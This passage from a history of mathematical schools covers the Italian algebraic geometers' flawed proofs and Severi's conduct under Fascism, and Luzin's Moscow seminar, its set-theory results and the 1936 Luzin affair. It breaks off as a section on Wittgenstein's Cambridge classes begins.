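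Castelnuovo was more careful. In an 1889 paper he used a principle that nobody had proved, and told his readers so. He thought such attempts were useful as long as the author said what he had proved and what he had only assumed.

### The completeness theorem and its gap, 1904–1921

The school's longest dispute was about how curves can move on a surface. One example is the surface whose points are pairs (a, b), where a lies on a curve E of genus one and b lies on a straight line. Each point a gives one line on the surface. As a travels along E, this line sweeps across the surface, and no rational formula links one position to another. The lines move in one independent way, and the irregularity q of this surface is 1. According to what the geometers called the fundamental theorem, curves on any surface can move in exactly q independent ways, not counting movements that come from changing the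 coefficients of an equation.

To prove this, the geometers compared a curve C with its neighbours in a family. A neighbour crosses C at certain points, and as the neighbour approaches C, these points approach a limiting position. In the plane, for example, a line rotated slightly about a point P meets its old position only at P, so the limiting position is P. All the limiting positions make up the characteristic system of the family. The largest possible system can be calculated from C and the surface, and the characteristic system is complete if it includes every position in that largest system. The characteristic system for lines in the plane is complete because a line can be rotated about any of its points.

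The completeness theorem states that the characteristic system is complete whenever C is sufficiently general and its family includes every curve that C can move to. Roughly, every infinitesimal movement of C that the geometry permits then extends to an actual movement. The fundamental theorem follows by a short dimension count.

Roth writes in his 1963 obituary *Francesco Severi* that in 1904 Severi told an astonished Enriques that characteristic systems could be defined for any continuous family. Within months Enriques produced a proof of completeness, and Severi soon added a different one. Castelnuovo used the theorem in 1905 to complete the theory of irregular surfaces. Other geometers accepted both proofs for more than fifteen years.

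In the first step of his proof, Enriques constructed, for each permitted position, a curve "infinitely near" to C that crosses C there. Mumford (2011) checked this construction in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* and found it correct. In the second step, Enriques assumed that an infinitely near curve must belong to an actual family of curves, which does not follow. He later explained the difficulty with two surfaces that touch along a curve. The plane z = 0 and the surface z = y², for instance, touch along the x-axis. A point of the plane at a small distance ε from the axis lies only ε² below the other surface, and a first approximation treats ε² as zero. To that approximation the point lies on both surfaces, although they actually meet only along the axis.

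In 1910 Henri Poincaré proved the fundamental theorem by a different method. He cut the surface into a family of curves of genus p. On each curve, he chose p points by requiring that p sums of integrals take prescribed values. As the curve varies within the family, these points trace out a new curve on the surface. Poincaré had to set p − q of the values to zero but could choose the other q freely, so the new curves vary in q independent ways.

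Severi discovered the gap in 1921, in a series of notes meant to simplify Poincaré's proof, and he criticised his own argument of 1905 along with Enriques's. The theory of surfaces was safe because Poincaré had proved the theorem, but his proof depends on integrals, although the theorem is purely algebraic. Enriques and Severi wanted a proof by the school's own methods and spent much of the rest of their lives looking for one.

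### Severi takes over

Severi had earned his reputation. His best-known theorem came to him one winter night as he walked through Padua. It states that every surface has a finite set of basic curves from which one can obtain all the others, ignoring continuous movement and allowing multiples. In 1907 he and Enriques won a French Academy prize for joint work.

Severi's standards dropped during or after the First World War, in which he served in the artillery. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, describe his pre-war papers as careful and the later ones as overconfident, with more conjecture than proof. Roth noticed the same change and attributes it to Severi's other duties, which now included running a bank, an engineering faculty and a farm. According to Roth, Severi had once taken immense pains over his manuscripts, but now he dictated a few pages when he felt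 like it, sometimes by telephone, and neglected the proofs.

Severi became the most powerful mathematician in Italy. In 1921 he beat Enriques to a chair in Rome. He opposed Fascism at the time, and he signed Benedetto Croce's anti-Fascist manifesto and resigned as rector of the university after the murder of the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti. But in 1929 the regime struck Enriques's name from the list for its new Accademia d'Italia at the last moment and made Severi the only mathematician in it. From then on he supported the government. Giacardi and Tealdi (2015), in *Francesco Severi and mathematics teaching in secondary schools*, report that he helped to draft a loyalty oath for professors and joined the Fascist Party in 1932.

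In 1938 the racial laws drove Jewish scholars out of the universities, including Enriques, whose chair Severi immediately took over. In 1939 Severi also took over the school for the history of science that Enriques had founded, which later closed. The government banned schoolbooks by Jewish authors, and Severi, who was president of a publishing house, replaced Enriques's successful geometry textbooks with his own. Also in 1939, he founded a national institute for advanced mathematics in Rome, and he managed every detail of it until his death. Francesco Tricomi, a mathematician who lived through the period, called him the "godfather" of Italian mathematics under Fascism, but said he was irreproachable as a scientist.

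Tricomi was too generous, because Severi's position affected the mathematics as well. He could publish and teach doubtful results, and few people in Italy could object. The laws of 1938 had also cost Beniamino Segre his post. Segre, a former student of Severi's, was apparently the one who had found a serious problem in Enriques's latest attempt to prove the completeness theorem.

### The quarrel over the proof, 1936–1957

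Enriques had published that attempt in 1936 and called it fully rigorous. Segre offered a proof in 1938, but it could not be repaired. In 1942 Enriques and Severi published rival proofs in the same volume of a Swiss journal, and both were wrong. Two years later Severi admitted that there had been no progress on the question since his own work in 1921.

Enriques told his side in a 1945 letter to Segre. He had found Severi's exposition obscure and therefore doubtful, and then discovered a mistake in his own proof, which also revealed the one in Severi's. He complained that he had not been free to add anything to his paper, although Severi had been able to add a note. He still believed that his older argument was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete".

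After Enriques died in 1946, Castelnuovo edited his last book and printed the argument with a warning that it had many gaps. Severi lectured for about twelve years from the proof sheets of a book on the subject. He evidently held the book back because he hoped to find the missing proof, but it came out in 1957 without one.

In lectures published in 1966, Mumford called this an "endless and depressing controversy", although each author usually conceded an error once somebody had pointed it out. The problem, according to De Toffoli and Fontanari, was that the geometers accepted one incorrect proof after another of the same theorem. When Percy Heawood found a gap in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, eleven years after it was published, mathematicians quickly agreed that the proof failed. The Italians, however, had no definition of an infinitely near curve against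 which to test each new proof.

### What Enriques was missing

In 1936 Enriques proposed repeating the first step. Geometers can add and subtract curves on a surface, so the difference between C and an infinitely near curve is a tiny displacement. Adding this displacement to itself repeatedly should give a second step, then a third, and eventually a real movement. He could not justify this because he had no rules for calculating with infinitely near curves.

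Alexander Grothendieck's new foundations of the 1960s supplied the rules. A first step becomes a quantity ε that is not zero but whose square is zero. Take two such quantities, ε₁ and ε₂, and let s be their sum. Then

s² = ε₁² + 2ε₁ε₂ + ε₂² = 2ε₁ε₂,

which is not zero, while s³ is zero. So the sum of two first steps is good to second order. In the same way the sum of n first steps satisfies sⁿ = n! ε₁ε₂…εₙ, where n! is the product 1·2·…·n, and is good to order n. Enriques was right that repetition turns a first step into a longer one.

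The calculation works only if n! is not zero. In characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the term 2ε₁ε₂ disappears, and the sum of two first steps goes no further than one. Mumford notes that the fundamental theorem is false for many surfaces in characteristic p, so any correct proof has to use a fact special to characteristic 0. Enriques and Severi worked only with complex numbers and had no reason to look for such a fact.

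As a student, Mumford had learned that the Italians were hopelessly stuck. After studying the 1936 paper, he credited Enriques with a nearly complete proof, though one only about as rigorous as Leibniz's calculus. He wrote that Enriques's intuitions, unlike Severi's, "never seemed to fail him".

### Two false theorems

In 1934 Severi claimed that on every surface a fixed, finite number of parameters is enough to describe zero-cycles up to rational equivalence. A zero-cycle is a finite set of points, each with a whole-number multiplicity. Two zero-cycles are rationally equivalent, roughly, if a family whose parameter runs along a straight line connects them. In the plane any two points lie on a line, so all points are equivalent. In 1968 Mumford proved that Severi's claim is false for every surface whose geometric genus is greater than 0.

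Such a surface has an expression f dx dy that never becomes infinite. A set of n points has 2n parameters, two for each point, and adding up the expression over the n points gives a similar expression on the space of all such sets. This sum vanishes along any family of equivalent sets. By linear algebra, it can vanish only on families with at most n parameters. That leaves at least n parameters to distinguish classes, and since n can be as large as one likes, no fixed number of parameters is enough.

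Severi already had the main tool for this refutation. According to Roth, he had proved in 1933 that the sum vanishes along equivalent sets, but he seems never to have applied this result to his own claim. His pupils often had to look for uses of the theory of rational equivalence, and Roth thought practically nothing could be done with it. That verdict was too harsh, because the theory became a standard tool once others had rebuilt it.

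The other claim was about nodes, points where a surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1946 Severi published a supposed proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 of them. Fifty years later Wolf Barth found one with 65:

4(φ²x² − y²)(φ²y² − z²)(φ²z² − x²) = (1 + 2φ)(x² + y² + z² − 1)²,

where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. One can find the nodes almost by hand. The left side is zero on six planes through the origin, which meet in pairs along 15 lines. Each line pierces the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1 at two points. Near such a point the equation looks like uv = w², which is a cone, so this gives 30 nodes. Another 15 lie at infinity, one in the direction of each line.

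The last 20 nodes depend on the constant 1 + 2φ. Along the diagonal x = y = z = t, the equation reduces to 4t⁶ = (3t² − 1)², which has a double root at t = 1, and the point (1, 1, 1) is a node. The surface's symmetry produces the other 19. According to EPFL's entry on Barth surfaces, no surface of degree six has more than 65 nodes.

Both claims were more serious errors than a slip in a minor calculation, and Severi never accepted that his arguments were inadequate, according to the encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry*. A reader in 1950 could not easily tell which of his theorems to trust, because he gave much the same kind of proof for the true ones as for the false ones.

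### Zariski and Weil rebuild the foundations

Oscar Zariski, who did much of the repair work, had learned the subject from the Italians. He came from Kobryn, now in Belarus, and arrived in Rome in 1921 with no money. Castelnuovo took him on a three-hour walk through the city, and Zariski realised afterwards that it had been an oral examination in every branch of mathematics. Mumford (1986), in *Oscar Zariski*, recalls that Zariski liked to quote Castelnuovo's remark, "Oscar, you are here with us, but are not one of us," which referred to Zariski's doubts about the proofs.

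Zariski moved to Johns Hopkins in 1927. The next year he published a repair of an incomplete proof by Severi, who was displeased and published his own correction. Another of Severi's incomplete papers had led people to believe that all plane curves with the same degree and the same number of nodes belong to one family. Zariski studied cusps, sharp points like the one at the origin of y² = x³, and found two curves of degree six, each with six cusps, that belong to different families. Severi's statement about nodes is true for curves that consist of a single piece, but nobody proved this until Joe Harris in 1986.

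Zariski then wrote a book, *Algebraic Surfaces*, to explain the Italians' main results to a wider audience. He had to examine every proof, and by the time he finished in 1935 he had lost, in his words, "the geometric paradise in which I so happily had been living". He had already begun to learn modern algebra, partly from Emmy Noether, Max's daughter, who taught at Bryn Mawr College from 1933 until her death in April 1935. Over the next fifteen years he translated one geometric idea after another into algebra.

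The curve y² = x³ illustrates Zariski's method. He would study the polynomial functions on the curve rather than its picture. The fraction t = y/x is not one of these functions, but it satisfies t² = x, so it stays finite at the cusp. Once t is added, x = t² and y = t³, so all the functions become polynomials in t. These are the functions on a straight line, so the cusp has gone. Anyone who knows algebra can check each step without seeing anything in Enriques's sense. Surfaces and three-dimensional shapes are far harder, but Zariski showed algebraically that one can remove their singular points too. The Italians had been unable to solve the three-dimensional case.

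The French mathematician André Weil came to the problem from number theory, where he needed geometry over finite number systems, and pictures are of little help there. His *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* (1946) dealt with intersection multiplicity, among other things. The line y = 0 meets the parabola y = x² at one point that should count twice, since a slightly higher line meets it at two. Severi handled such cases by moving the shapes and appealing to continuity, while Weil gave a definition that works over any number system. Weil and Zariski exchanged many letters and rarely agreed, but Weil later called Zariski the only algebraic geometer whose work he trusted.

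### Whether the school was careless

Weil himself defended the Italians in his 1946 book, arguing that the first explorers of a new field may take a good deal for granted and that strict rigour at that stage would only do harm. Brigaglia's *The Creation and Persistence of National Schools* opens with this passage.

De Toffoli and Fontanari give a more detailed defence, arguing that the geometers had standards that served them for several decades. They distinguish rigour, roughly the possibility of turning an argument into a formal proof, from the standards by which a community accepts proofs in practice. In a healthy field the two agree well enough. They divide the school's history into three phases. Up to the end of the 1920s its members used intuition heavily and the school seemed to work well. In the 1930s and 1940s its accepted proofs visibly fell short of rigour, and from the 1950s outsiders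 rejected its methods.

This is persuasive for the theorems but less so for the proofs. The failed arguments of 1904 and 1905 come from the school's best years, as does the prize-winning work of 1907, in which Enriques and Severi used an argument that, as Roth reports, leads to false conclusions when applied to other surfaces. In both cases the result was right but the proof was wrong. The early geometers probably avoided false theorems because they tested a statement on many models before trying to prove it. Enriques kept this habit and preferred concrete examples, but Severi moved on to general theories for which he had few examples, so a weak proof was often the only check he had left.

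In their own answer, Enriques and Severi both distinguished the rigour of single steps from a larger kind, which Severi called "substantial" and which consists in being faithful to the geometrical facts. Someone who can see the facts may be right more often than someone who checks steps, but a teacher cannot easily pass this ability on. Conforto had worked closely with Enriques and still could not see what Enriques saw, and he had no other way to find out whether it was true.

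### Politics or method

Historians of Italian mathematics blame the school's decline largely on politics. Nastasi and Rogora (2020), in *From internationalization to autarky*, describe how the international outlook of Castelnuovo, Enriques and their colleagues in Rome gave way to a short-sighted self-sufficiency, represented mainly by Severi. In their view, this made it harder for Italian mathematicians to keep up with changes in their subject. Giacardi and Tealdi also count the break with foreign mathematicians among the causes of the decline, and say that Severi founded his institute in 1939 partly to reverse it.

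The dates suggest that the school's decline began with its methods. The gap in the completeness theorem predates Fascism, Severi's work had become careless before Mussolini took power, and Zariski had doubts as a student in the early 1920s. A free Italy would still have needed the new algebra. But politics probably made the decline much worse. Emmy Noether and Bartel van der Waerden were developing that algebra in Germany in the 1920s, and Italian geometers could have learned it as Zariski did. But Severi, whose theorems most needed checking, controlled the posts and the institute, and after 1938 several of the people best able to check his work had lost their jobs.

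The criticism finally came from abroad. At the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam, Weil and his younger colleague Pierre Samuel interrupted Severi's talk so often that he could not finish it. In the preface to his 1957 book, Severi came close to conceding that the era of classical Italian geometry was over.

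## Nikolai Luzin's seminar in Moscow and the students who left it, 1914–1936

Nikolai Luzin's seminar at Moscow University, which began in 1914, studied functions and infinite sets. It trained many of the leading Soviet mathematicians, including Pavel Aleksandrov and Andrei Kolmogorov. Unlike the Italian geometers, its members worked from definitions exact enough that a student was able to prove a famous mathematician wrong in 1916. Within about ten years they also ran into questions that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle. Most of the students moved to other fields, and in 1936 several of them testified against Luzin before a commission of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

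### French set theory comes to Moscow

Around 1900 the pupils of Pafnuty Chebyshev in St Petersburg dominated Russian mathematics and thought little of work that had no applications. Moscow's mathematicians wanted a field in which they would not have to follow St Petersburg. *The Origins of the Moscow School of the Theory of Functions* (Demidov, 2014) traces their choice partly to Nikolai Bugaev, a Moscow professor who was also a philosopher. The functions that classical analysis preferred are so smooth that their values on a tiny interval determine them everywhere. Bugaev associated them with determinism, which he rejected, and he called for a mathematics of discontinuous functions. His own attempt to develop one had little success. But in France Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue were building such a theory on Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, and Moscow students could hear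 lectures on it from 1900.

Luzin came to the university in 1901, intending to become an engineer, and Bugaev's former student Dmitri Egorov discovered his talent. In *Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin at the crossroads of the dramatic events*, Demidov (2021) writes that revolutionary friends filled Luzin's rented room with bombs and leaflets in 1905, and that Egorov sent him to Paris to keep him out of trouble. Luzin went abroad again from 1910 to 1914, first to Göttingen and then to Paris, where he got to know Borel and Lebesgue.

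Historians usually date the Moscow school from two theorems published in Paris, Egorov's in 1911 and Luzin's in 1912. Luzin proved that one can make any measurable function continuous by changing it on a set of arbitrarily small measure, or total length. For example, the function that is 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else is discontinuous at every point. For any positive number ε, one can list the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have a total length of at most ε, and changing the function to 0 inside them makes it 0 everywhere, and therefore continuous.

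### Luzitania

Luzin came home in the summer of 1914, and that autumn he began a special course on functions with a seminar attached. University students were exempt from conscription, so he had an audience despite the war. The first members included Aleksandrov, Dmitri Menshov, Aleksandr Khinchin and Mikhail Suslin, who came from a peasant family in Saratov province. Pavel Urysohn joined soon after. According to Demidov, they adored Luzin and felt like members of an order of knights. The group called itself Luzitania. Neretin (2017), in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*, dates the name to 1920–21, but historians now use it for the whole school.

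Luzin's thesis, *The Integral and the Trigonometric Series*, came out in 1915. The university gave him a doctorate for it without a master's degree, which had not happened for sixty years, according to the anniversary article *Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin* (1974). Mathematicians in St Petersburg were less impressed. In a popular anecdote, the academician Vladimir Steklov leafs through the thesis, finds few formulas, and says, "Is this mathematics? No, this is philosophy."

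In Moscow the thesis served as a list of problems, many about trigonometric series, which are infinite sums of sine and cosine waves. In 1916 Menshov constructed a series that adds up to zero almost everywhere, that is, outside a set of measure zero, although its coefficients are not all zero. So a function's values almost everywhere are not enough to determine its series.

Luzin also conjectured that the Fourier series of a function f, a sum of waves given by a standard formula, converges almost everywhere whenever the integral of f² is finite. In 1922 Kolmogorov, a nineteen-year-old student, constructed a function whose Fourier series diverges almost everywhere. For this function the integral of |f| is finite but the integral of f² is not, so the example did not disprove the conjecture, but it showed that a finite integral of |f| is not enough to guarantee convergence almost everywhere.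 The Swedish mathematician Lennart Carleson proved Luzin's conjecture in 1965.

The seminar continued through the revolution and the civil war. In 1918 Luzin and some of his students moved to the textile town of Ivanovo-Voznesensk to escape hunger, and taught at the polytechnic there. When he visited Moscow, whoever was in the city gathered for a seminar. Regular meetings resumed in 1922. By then a second generation of students was arriving, including Kolmogorov, Nina Bari, Mikhail Lavrentiev, Lazar Lyusternik, Lev Shnirelman, Petr Novikov and Lyudmila Keldysh.

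### Aleksandrov and Suslin, 1915–1917

The seminar's most important discovery was about Borel sets, which one can build from intervals by repeatedly combining a list of sets into one, taking the points they all share, or taking everything outside a set. For example, the numbers with infinitely many 7s among their decimals form a Borel set. The numbers with a 7 in the k-th place make up a collection of intervals. Combining these collections for every k greater than n gives the numbers with a 7 somewhere after the n-th place. The numbers that satisfy this for every n are the ones with infinitely many 7s. Before 1916 mathematicians believed they would never need any other kind of set in practice.

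Aleksandrov's first problem concerned Cantor's continuum hypothesis. Cantor had proved that the points of a line are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, can contain them all. He hypothesized that every uncountable set of points on the line has as many members as the whole line. In the summer of 1915 Aleksandrov proved this for Borel sets, and he published the result in 1916. According to the encyclopedia entry *Aleksandrov (or Alexandroff), Pavel Sergeevich*, Luzin had doubted that Aleksandrov's method would work and suggested another, but Aleksandrov persisted with his own.

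The idea is to split the set repeatedly. If a set is uncountable, there are two separate intervals that each contain uncountably many of its points, each of these contains two smaller intervals with the same property, and so on. Each infinite sequence of choices between the left and right intervals leads to a different point, and there are as many such sequences as points on a line. The difficulty is ensuring that all these points belong to the set.

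Aleksandrov solved this with a new way of writing Borel sets. He attached an interval to every finite list of whole numbers, so that an infinite sequence such as 3, 1, 4, … gives the intervals attached to (3), (3, 1), (3, 1, 4), and so on. A point belongs to the set if, for some sequence, it lies in all of that sequence's intervals.

In the summer of 1916, Luzin told Suslin to read critically a paper that Lebesgue had published in 1905. Lebesgue had treated it as obvious that the projection of a Borel set is a Borel set. The projection of a set in the plane onto the x-axis consists of the x-coordinates of its points. Lebesgue assumed that if each set in a sequence lies inside the one before, the projection of their intersection is the intersection of their projections.

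This is false. Let the n-th set be the part of the strip between x = 0 and x = 1 that lies above height n. Each set's shadow is the whole interval from 0 to 1. But no point lies above every n, so the sets have no common part, and the shadow of their common part is empty.

The conclusion was false as well as the step. Suslin used Aleksandrov's construction to show that some projections of Borel sets are not Borel. Mathematicians now call all projections of Borel sets analytic sets. Luzin later gave an example of an analytic set that is not Borel. It consists of the numbers x whose continued fraction a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …)) contains infinitely many a's, taken in order, such that each divides the next. The positions of these a's can be encoded as a second number, y. Checking whether a given y works for x requires only a list of divisions, so the pairs (x, y) that pass the test form a Borel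 set in the plane. Luzin's set is the projection of that Borel set, because x belongs to it exactly when at least one y works.

A proof that some analytic set is not Borel can follow Cantor's reasoning. One can label the analytic sets with numbers so that the set D of labels that belong to the sets they label is also analytic. If D were Borel, its complement, the set of numbers outside D, would also be Borel. The complement would therefore be analytic and have a label b. If b is in D, it belongs to the set it labels, which is the complement of D. If b is outside D, it belongs to the set it labels, so it is in D. Both cases are impossible, so D is not Borel. Suslin also proved that a set is Borel if and only if both it and its complement are analytic.

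The Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński, later a leader of the Warsaw school of set theory, was living in Moscow because Russia had interned him as an Austrian subject. He saw Suslin hand Luzin the manuscript, and recalled that Luzin took it very seriously, confirmed the mistake and guided Suslin's work. Lebesgue's mistake had gone unnoticed for eleven years, almost as long as the gap in the Italians' completeness theorem, but this time one counterexample settled the matter. Suslin's note appeared in Paris in 1917. It was the only paper he published before he died of typhus in 1919.

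### Questions that the axioms leave open

After Aleksandrov's success with Borel sets, Luzin set him to work on the full continuum hypothesis. Luzin had spent several months in 1910 trying to prove it himself, and his failure had left him in a poor mental state. He had also dreamed that a gifted young man would appear and solve the problem, according to the University of Seville's *Luzin and the Soviets*. Aleksandrov, who was about twenty, failed too. He gave up mathematics for a time and long resented Luzin for it.

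Luzin meanwhile extended Suslin's discovery. If one starts from Borel sets in spaces of several dimensions and keeps taking projections and complements, one gets what Luzin called the projective sets. He and his students asked two things about each new class. They wanted to know whether its members are all measurable, so that each has a definite length. They also wanted to know whether every uncountable member contains a perfect set, which is a closed set without isolated points and always has as many points as the whole line. The table gives the answers that follow from the usual axioms:

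| Class of sets | Are all of them measurable? | Does every uncountable one contain a perfect set? |
|---|---|---|
| Borel sets | Yes | Yes |
| Analytic sets | Yes | Yes |
| Complements of analytic sets | Yes | Undecided |
| Projections of those complements | Undecided | Undecided |

By 1917 Luzin and Suslin had answered several questions about analytic sets, including whether they are all measurable, but the school could not answer the same questions for projective sets in general. In 1925 Luzin wrote that nobody knew, and nobody would ever know, whether every projective set is measurable. He concluded that the tools of set theory were insufficient and that mathematicians would have to revise its foundations.

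To prove that axioms leave a question open, one has to describe two universes of sets that satisfy the axioms, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. In the late 1930s Kurt Gödel constructed a universe that contains only sets one can define step by step from earlier ones. The continuum hypothesis is true there, so nobody can refute it from the axioms if the axioms are consistent.

Gödel's universe also contains a projective set that is not measurable. In this universe, the numbers between 0 and 1 can be arranged in a projective order in which only countably many numbers come before any given one. The set consists of the points (x, y) in the unit square for which x comes before y in this order. Each horizontal line meets the set in only countably many points, which have a total length of 0, so the set's area would have to be 0. But the set contains all but countably many of the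 points on each vertical line across the square, so its area would also have to be 1, and it therefore has no area. Gödel announced the result about projective sets without a full proof, and Novikov, who had stayed in Luzin's subject, published one in 1951.

In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to add new numbers to a universe of sets while keeping the axioms true. By adding enough of them he made the continuum hypothesis false, so nobody can prove it from the axioms either. Robert Solovay then used Cohen's method to construct a universe in which every projective set is measurable. He assumed that one can consistently add an axiom for an "inaccessible" cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. Saharon Shelah later proved that an assumption of this strength is necessary.

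Luzin's seminar could not have settled these questions, however talented its members were, because everything they did can be carried out from the usual axioms. Those axioms hold both in Gödel's universe, where some projective sets are not measurable, and in Solovay's, where all of them are, so they cannot prove either answer. According to the University of Seville, Luzin's prediction was correct in this sense.

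But "never" was too strong. In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel showed that if we accept axioms asserting that infinite sizes far larger than Solovay's exist, then every projective set is measurable and every uncountable one contains a perfect set. Many set theorists accept these large-cardinal axioms, partly because they give such an orderly picture of the projective sets, and therefore have an answer. The axioms do not decide the continuum hypothesis, however.

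Luzin would probably not have been satisfied with a proof of independence. Demidov writes that he foresaw one long before Gödel's work. But in a 1927 lecture Luzin rejected the comparison with geometry, where one can accept or deny Euclid's parallel axiom and get a consistent theory either way. He thought that the points of a line were "a single kind of reality", so the question of how many there are had to have one true answer, even if humans could not find it.

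### Topology, probability and other fields

Aleksandrov and Urysohn left first, turning to topology in the early 1920s, and soon had students of their own, including Lev Pontryagin. They left several years before Luzin declared the questions about projective sets hopeless, so the difficulty of those questions cannot be the only reason, though Aleksandrov had already met one unanswerable question in 1916. Kolmogorov complained instead that Luzin had put some of Kolmogorov's work aside because he disliked its methods.

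Other students left because Luzin's techniques worked so well in other fields, such as probability. If someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the results are the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and the probability that this number lies in a given set is the measure of that set. "Almost everywhere" then means "with probability 1", so a student trained in Luzin's seminar already knew much of the mathematics that probability theory needed. Khinchin and Kolmogorov both moved into the field, and in 1933 Kolmogorov published axioms for probability based on measure, which are still standard. Khinchin also applied measure to number theory, proving that for almost every number, the geometric mean of the first n terms of its continued fraction approaches the same constant, about 2.685, as n grows.

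Luzin continued with Novikov, Keldysh and a few others, and in 1930 he published a book in Paris summing up their work, with a preface by Lebesgue. He seems to have seen the danger of specialising too much, because after visiting Warsaw in 1926 he wrote that exclusive attention to set theory was "too narrow, too one-sided". But the loss of his students hurt him. Neretin thinks the break-up was natural and good for mathematics, although the quarrels were unusually bitter, and adds that Luzin did not understand the new mathematics being created around him.

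### The case against Luzin, July 1936

The political police arrested Egorov in October 1930, and in November a group that included Lyusternik, Shnirelman and Pontryagin publicly denounced him and other "reactionary" professors. Egorov died in Kazan the following year. Luzin left the university and took refuge in an aerodynamics institute, but in March 1935 he became head of the Academy's mathematical group, in effect the chief mathematician of the Soviet Union. According to Neretin, most Moscow mathematicians thought him unfit for the post.

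The attack began after Luzin published a newspaper article praising a school's mathematics test results. On 2 July 1936 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused him of hypocritical praise that hid the school's failings. The next day it printed an anonymous article that called him an enemy in a Soviet mask. *The 1936 Luzin affair*, Smithies's review of the published minutes, lists five charges. Luzin had supposedly praised weak work, published his best papers in the West and only second-rate ones at home, claimed his pupils' results as his own, kept good young candidates out of the Academy, and held on to reactionary ideas from Tsarist times.

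A commission of the Academy met five times between 7 and 15 July. Aleksandrov, Khinchin, Kolmogorov, Lyusternik and Shnirelman all spoke against Luzin, their former teacher. Some speakers invented political charges, but Aleksandrov and Kolmogorov kept to scientific and ethical ones, and Aleksandrov several times defended Luzin against political accusations. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein and the naval engineer Aleksei Krylov defended Luzin in the commission. Menshov and Bari opposed the campaign openly. Historians disagree about whether Aleksei Lyapunov, a younger student, joined the attack. Neretin counts him among the attackers on Bari's evidence, while Glutsyuk (2022), in *The Case of Academician Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin*, writes that he took no part.

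The charge that Luzin stole from his pupils mattered most to the mathematicians. Aleksandrov argued that Luzin had taken over Suslin's work. Luzin's supporters pointed to Lebesgue's preface to Luzin's 1930 book, which joked that Luzin was happy only when he could credit his own discoveries to somebody else. On 13 July Aleksandrov replied that this generosity was a deliberate cover that let Luzin flatter a famous foreigner while robbing his students. By that reasoning, any evidence of Luzin's honesty could be used against him. The accusers had also expected Novikov and Lavrentiev, two of Luzin's supposed victims, to join them, but both refused.

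The tone changed after the first three meetings, which had grown steadily more hostile. On 11 July one speaker had raised the question of expelling Luzin from the Academy. Before the fourth meeting the chairman, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, apparently talked to Stalin, who asked for facts and academic language. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had also written a letter defending Luzin. Semen Kutateladze's *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia* states that it went to the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov, with copies to the members of the Politburo. *Pavel Florensky and his world* (2023) names Stalin as the recipient.

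Luzin escaped with a warning that his conduct was not what one should expect of an academician. Smithies considers the commission's resolution mild because it left out the words about an enemy and harm to the Soviet Union. Kutateladze quotes the final clause, in which the commission declared that the evidence fully confirmed *Pravda*'s description of Luzin. Both accounts can be right, since the commission could drop the worst phrases and still endorse the newspaper.

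Luzin remained an academician but lost his university post and his power over appointments. Kutateladze describes him as an outcast until his death in 1950. That is hard to reconcile with the later positions Neretin lists, which include a professorship in Moscow from 1943 to 1947, or with the continued publication of his calculus textbook in large editions. The quarrel continued in 1946, when Luzin spoke against Aleksandrov's election to the Academy. Kolmogorov, who had understood Luzin to have promised his support, slapped him in the face. The Russian Academy of Sciences reversed the 1936 decision in 2012.

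### Politics, grievances and credit

After 1989 historians mostly explained the case by state politics. They argued that the Party used Luzin to teach scientists a lesson, and that the main organisers were Lev Mekhlis, the editor of *Pravda*, and Ernest Kolman, a Party official who had been attacking Luzin for years. Smithies thinks Kolman almost certainly wrote the anonymous article. Levin (2017), in *Anatomy of a Public Campaign*, calls Luzin the victim of the first Soviet mass-media campaign against publishing abroad. Smithies reports that publication abroad practically ceased afterwards, but Neretin says it stopped only later and for other reasons.

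Neretin and Kutateladze put more of the responsibility on the mathematicians. Their best evidence is a letter that Luzin sent to Sierpiński in June 1935, a year before the *Pravda* articles. Luzin wrote that Aleksandrov wanted to take his place in the Academy by claiming that all of Luzin's ideas came from Suslin. Sergei Novikov, the son of Novikov and Keldysh, recalled that his father had traced the article to a letter from Aleksandrov to a man with connections in the Party's Central Committee. The son was recalling his father's guess, but together with the 1935 letter it makes a purely political plot unlikely. Politics still decided how far the case went, since no mathematician could have stopped *Pravda* and the commission softened as soon as Stalin seemed to want it to.

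Aleksandrov's motives remain unclear. He may have resented his failure with the continuum problem, and he stood to gain an Academy seat. According to the University of Seville, the police very likely put pressure on him over his homosexuality, which was then a crime, but the university cites no document for this.

The dispute over credit was real, though nobody produced convincing proof of theft. In the same 1935 letter, Luzin complained that people were crediting Suslin with results that had never entered his head. Aleksandrov also believed he had received too little recognition for the construction Suslin had used. In *Pages from an Autobiography* (1979), a memoir he called "a subjective account", Aleksandrov recalled that Suslin had proposed the name "A-operation" for it. In 1936 he had told the commission that Suslin never said the letter A was in Aleksandrov's honour. Some accusers blamed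 Luzin for Suslin's death, but Khinchin, who was himself hostile to Luzin, called this an exaggeration.

Neretin also noticed that all but one of the five former students on Luzin's side, Lavrentiev, still worked on Luzin's subjects, while all but one of the six he lists on the other side, Lyapunov, had changed fields. Kutateladze suggests that the most gifted students had to free themselves from Luzin's ideas about mathematics, and that this turned into hatred of Luzin himself. The pattern fits that explanation, but students who had stayed in Luzin's field also had more reason to remain on good terms with him. Lavrentiev had moved to fluid dynamics and Luzin had offended him, yet he refused to join the attack.

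## Ludwig Wittgenstein's classes at Cambridge and the philosophers who followed him

Ludwig Wittgenstein taught philosophy at Cambridge from 1930 to 1947, with several breaks. He offered his classes no results like the theorems that Luzin's students could take into other fields. In notes for his teaching he wrote that he did not want students to agree with his opinions, but "to investigate the matter in the right way". His pupils adopted his way of working but disagreed about what his best-known argument proves.

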